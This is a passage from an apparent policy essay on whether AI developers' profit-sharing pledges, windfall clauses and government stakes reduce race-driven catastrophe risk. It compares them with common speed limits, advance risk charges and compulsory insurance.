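In the model, the winner always donates what it promised. Rivals who expect the winner to break its promise once the money arrives will race almost as hard as they would without the pledge. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the winner donates the promised half, the chance of disaster in the example is 55% instead of 28%.

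In this model, the clause makes development safer only if the firms also value the donations. If they don't, the clause reduces the payoffs from winning and losing in the same proportion, and no firm becomes more careful.

The essay *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* makes a related objection. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company would get 10% of its profits without a clause. With a clause that takes half the profits, she would get 5% but may decide how to give away another 50%. An executive with strong political views might prefer the clause and race harder because of it, while her rivals would fear what she might do with the money. The essay suggests that all the firms name the same beneficiaries in advance, such as everyone on earth equally. The independent distributor that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would also help. Anthropic's founders and board, however,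 have kept the power to choose who receives most of what they have promised.

Newer work shows that the design of a pledge matters as much as its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A company that moves faster is more likely to win a commercial prize, but has less time to learn how to make its systems safe. A catastrophe at one company ruins all three. The starting 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are useful mainly for comparing policies.

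In Gan's model, each company is worth something even if it loses the race, and the prize for winning is worth three times as much. If a pledge took two-thirds of the prize and nothing else, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%, even if the companies didn't care who got the money. But if every company gave away 5% of its total value, the risk would stay at 75%, because the pledge would shrink the prize and the companies' other value by the same proportion. A windfall clause, which exempts ordinary profits, is therefore better suited to slowing a race than a flat gift of shares.

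A rule that set the same slower pace for all three companies would work far better, reducing the risk to about 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, the risk would be 57%. The companies would also slow down if they had to publish every discovery immediately, since none could then get ahead. They would be sharing knowledge instead of profits, but Gan notes that foreign rivals would get the discoveries too.

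Experiments have not settled whether sharing the gains would make AGI development safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a race game were more likely to take the unsafe option when they were behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same kind of game to language models. The leader took the whole prize unless there was a tie, so the game could not show whether making the winner share would make players more careful.

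Money may not be the main motive for developing AGI. A founder who wants to shape the future, or who thinks a rival would be reckless with AGI, would still want to build it first even after pledging to give away all the profits.

### Persuading countries to accept safety rules

Even if a common rule would do more for safety than a pledge, sharing the gains might help persuade governments to accept the rule. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that past security agreements often offered countries benefits for joining or staying. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, promised help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

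*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that access to AI resources could attract countries that are not leading AI development to join such agreements. It also describes a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international body to certify countries that follow safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, so a country that refused the rules would lose access to much of the technology.

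Sharing the gains could reduce the risk if it stopped developers from moving to countries with weaker rules. But it works only if the leading countries take part, and they need anyone else's AI the least. Sharing the technology can also spread the danger. For example, India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

An inducement also differs from compensation because a country that refuses to cooperate must lose it. If Azerbaijan rejected the rules, its people would get nothing, though they would still face the risk.

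### A licence to proceed

Payment can make people feel entitled to do something they would otherwise avoid. When the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had day-care centres in Haifa fine parents for collecting their children late, about twice as many parents came late. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of coming late. A developer that has promised a share of its profits might feel that it has paid for the right to endanger people. The fine was only about $3, however, and a much larger one might have deterred parents from coming late.

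Critics of the 2026 pledges mostly worry about what developers get in return. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, an article by Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Bruce Schneier (2026), criticises the plan and argues that AI billionaires are open to public shareholding because they expect favourable policies worth more than the shares. Prospect suggests that the companies may also want protection from Chinese competition. In *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, calls such a stake "a recipe for cronyism and regulatory capture".

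A government stake could also ease investors' worries about regulation before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to an analyst quoted by CTV News. According to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*, Altman raised the idea with officials while urging Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring approval for new models.

Altman's stated aim is for Americans to get more of the gains from AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. He has also proposed a US-led international forum to set standards for AI (Axios). Anthropic has responded to doubts about its motives by saying that giving is part of how its founders want to run the company. Co-founder Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026) that some of the company's choices might conflict with its commercial interests.

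These explanations could be true, and a generous company may still enjoy the goodwill it earns. A government could test the company's motive by accepting the shares and still requiring approval for new models, since a company that wanted only to share its gains would have no reason to withdraw the offer.

### Living off AI shares

Even a sincere gift can make its recipients depend on the donor. A government that owned shares in AI companies, for example, would depend on their price. Sanders and Schneier point out that American public pension funds have rarely used their shares to make companies serve the public, because the funds' managers have a duty to earn money. Sanders and Schneier would prefer a tax on data centres' energy use and, separately, public AI models that compete with private ones.

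The OpenAI Foundation already has a financial conflict of interest over safety. Its safety committee can halt the release of an OpenAI model, but at the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140 billion of OpenAI equity. If halting a release halved the value of those shares, the Foundation would lose about $70 billion that it could have spent on medical research or on making AI safer.

Charities that receive the money may also hesitate to criticise its source. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition that monitors OpenAI, asking whether the Foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". It also reports that OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofit critics in litigation connected with its restructuring. In *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the news site Transformer expects effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the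 most good per dollar, to strongly influence the staff's giving. The movement has long funded research on AI safety, so some of the people best placed to judge Anthropic's models may come to rely on Anthropic's shares for their salaries.

### Should the money go to safety instead?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises total about $467 billion, or $57 for each person on earth. At the prices used earlier, reducing the chance of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.96%, would be worth about $72 to someone who lives on $1,000 a year. Nobody knows how much $467 billion of safety work would reduce the risk, but a small reduction would be enough to make it worth more than the cash. Safety work also protects people whom no payment scheme can reach.

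However, developers might respond by moving faster. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that each company spends on safety from 5% to 25% only reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, because the companies race harder. With the same spending and a common limit on speed, the chance falls to 4%.

### Charging for the risk in advance

Governments could instead give each developer a direct financial reason to reduce the risk. Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 trillion if it avoids a catastrophe, and it can spend $20 billion to reduce the risk from 2% to 1%. The table shows how much it would keep on average under three arrangements.

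| Arrangement | If the risk stays at 2% | If it pays to cut the risk to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | $980 billion | $970 billion |
| 20% of profits | $784 billion | $776 billion |
| Advance charge of $30 billion per percentage point of risk | $920 billion | $940 billion |

Only the advance charge makes the safety work profitable. The profit share takes a fifth of what the developer earns whether or not it does the safety work, so it gives the developer no new reason to be careful, apart from any effect on its rivals.

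In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a charge of this kind. Developers would pay the government a fee based on estimated risk each time they trained a model above a certain size. Trout contrasts this with the US scheme for nuclear power stations, which set fees by a plant's maximum output. That gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely once they had built it.

The risk is hard to measure. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty if people expect most of the others to be honest. To stop developers from lowering their own bills, the government could ignore each company's answers when setting its fee. But Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. If experts disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 10%, the charge could differ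 tenfold depending on whose estimate is used.

Some alternatives rely on simpler measurements. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggests basing a charge on an AI system's revenue multiplied by a score for how far the system departs from what humanity wants. But, like Senator Sanders's bill, this would charge nothing to a laboratory with a dangerous model and no sales. A tax on computing power would be easier to collect, and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that making computing power more expensive can improve safety when developers respond by cutting performance more than precautions. But the tax would still charge careful and careless developers the same amount for the same computers. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, likewise warn that a tax has to match the harm it is meant to address.

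Compulsory insurance could also give developers a financial reason to be safe. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), also by Trout, predicts that insurers would monitor developers and advise them on preventing disasters. Insurance would work best for disasters that leave an insurer able to pay, whereas a fee charged in advance could still discourage developers from risking extinction.

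Trout would spend the fees on safety research, but a government could pay some of the money to the people at risk without weakening developers' reason to be careful. But a fee large enough to change a developer's behaviour may be much smaller than the compensation it owes. Shared equally, $30 billion would give each person less than $4 for a one-point risk, while someone living on $1,000 a year would need $1,800 to be compensated. Paying everyone $1,800 would cost nearly $15 trillion, enough to make the developer in the example abandon the project.
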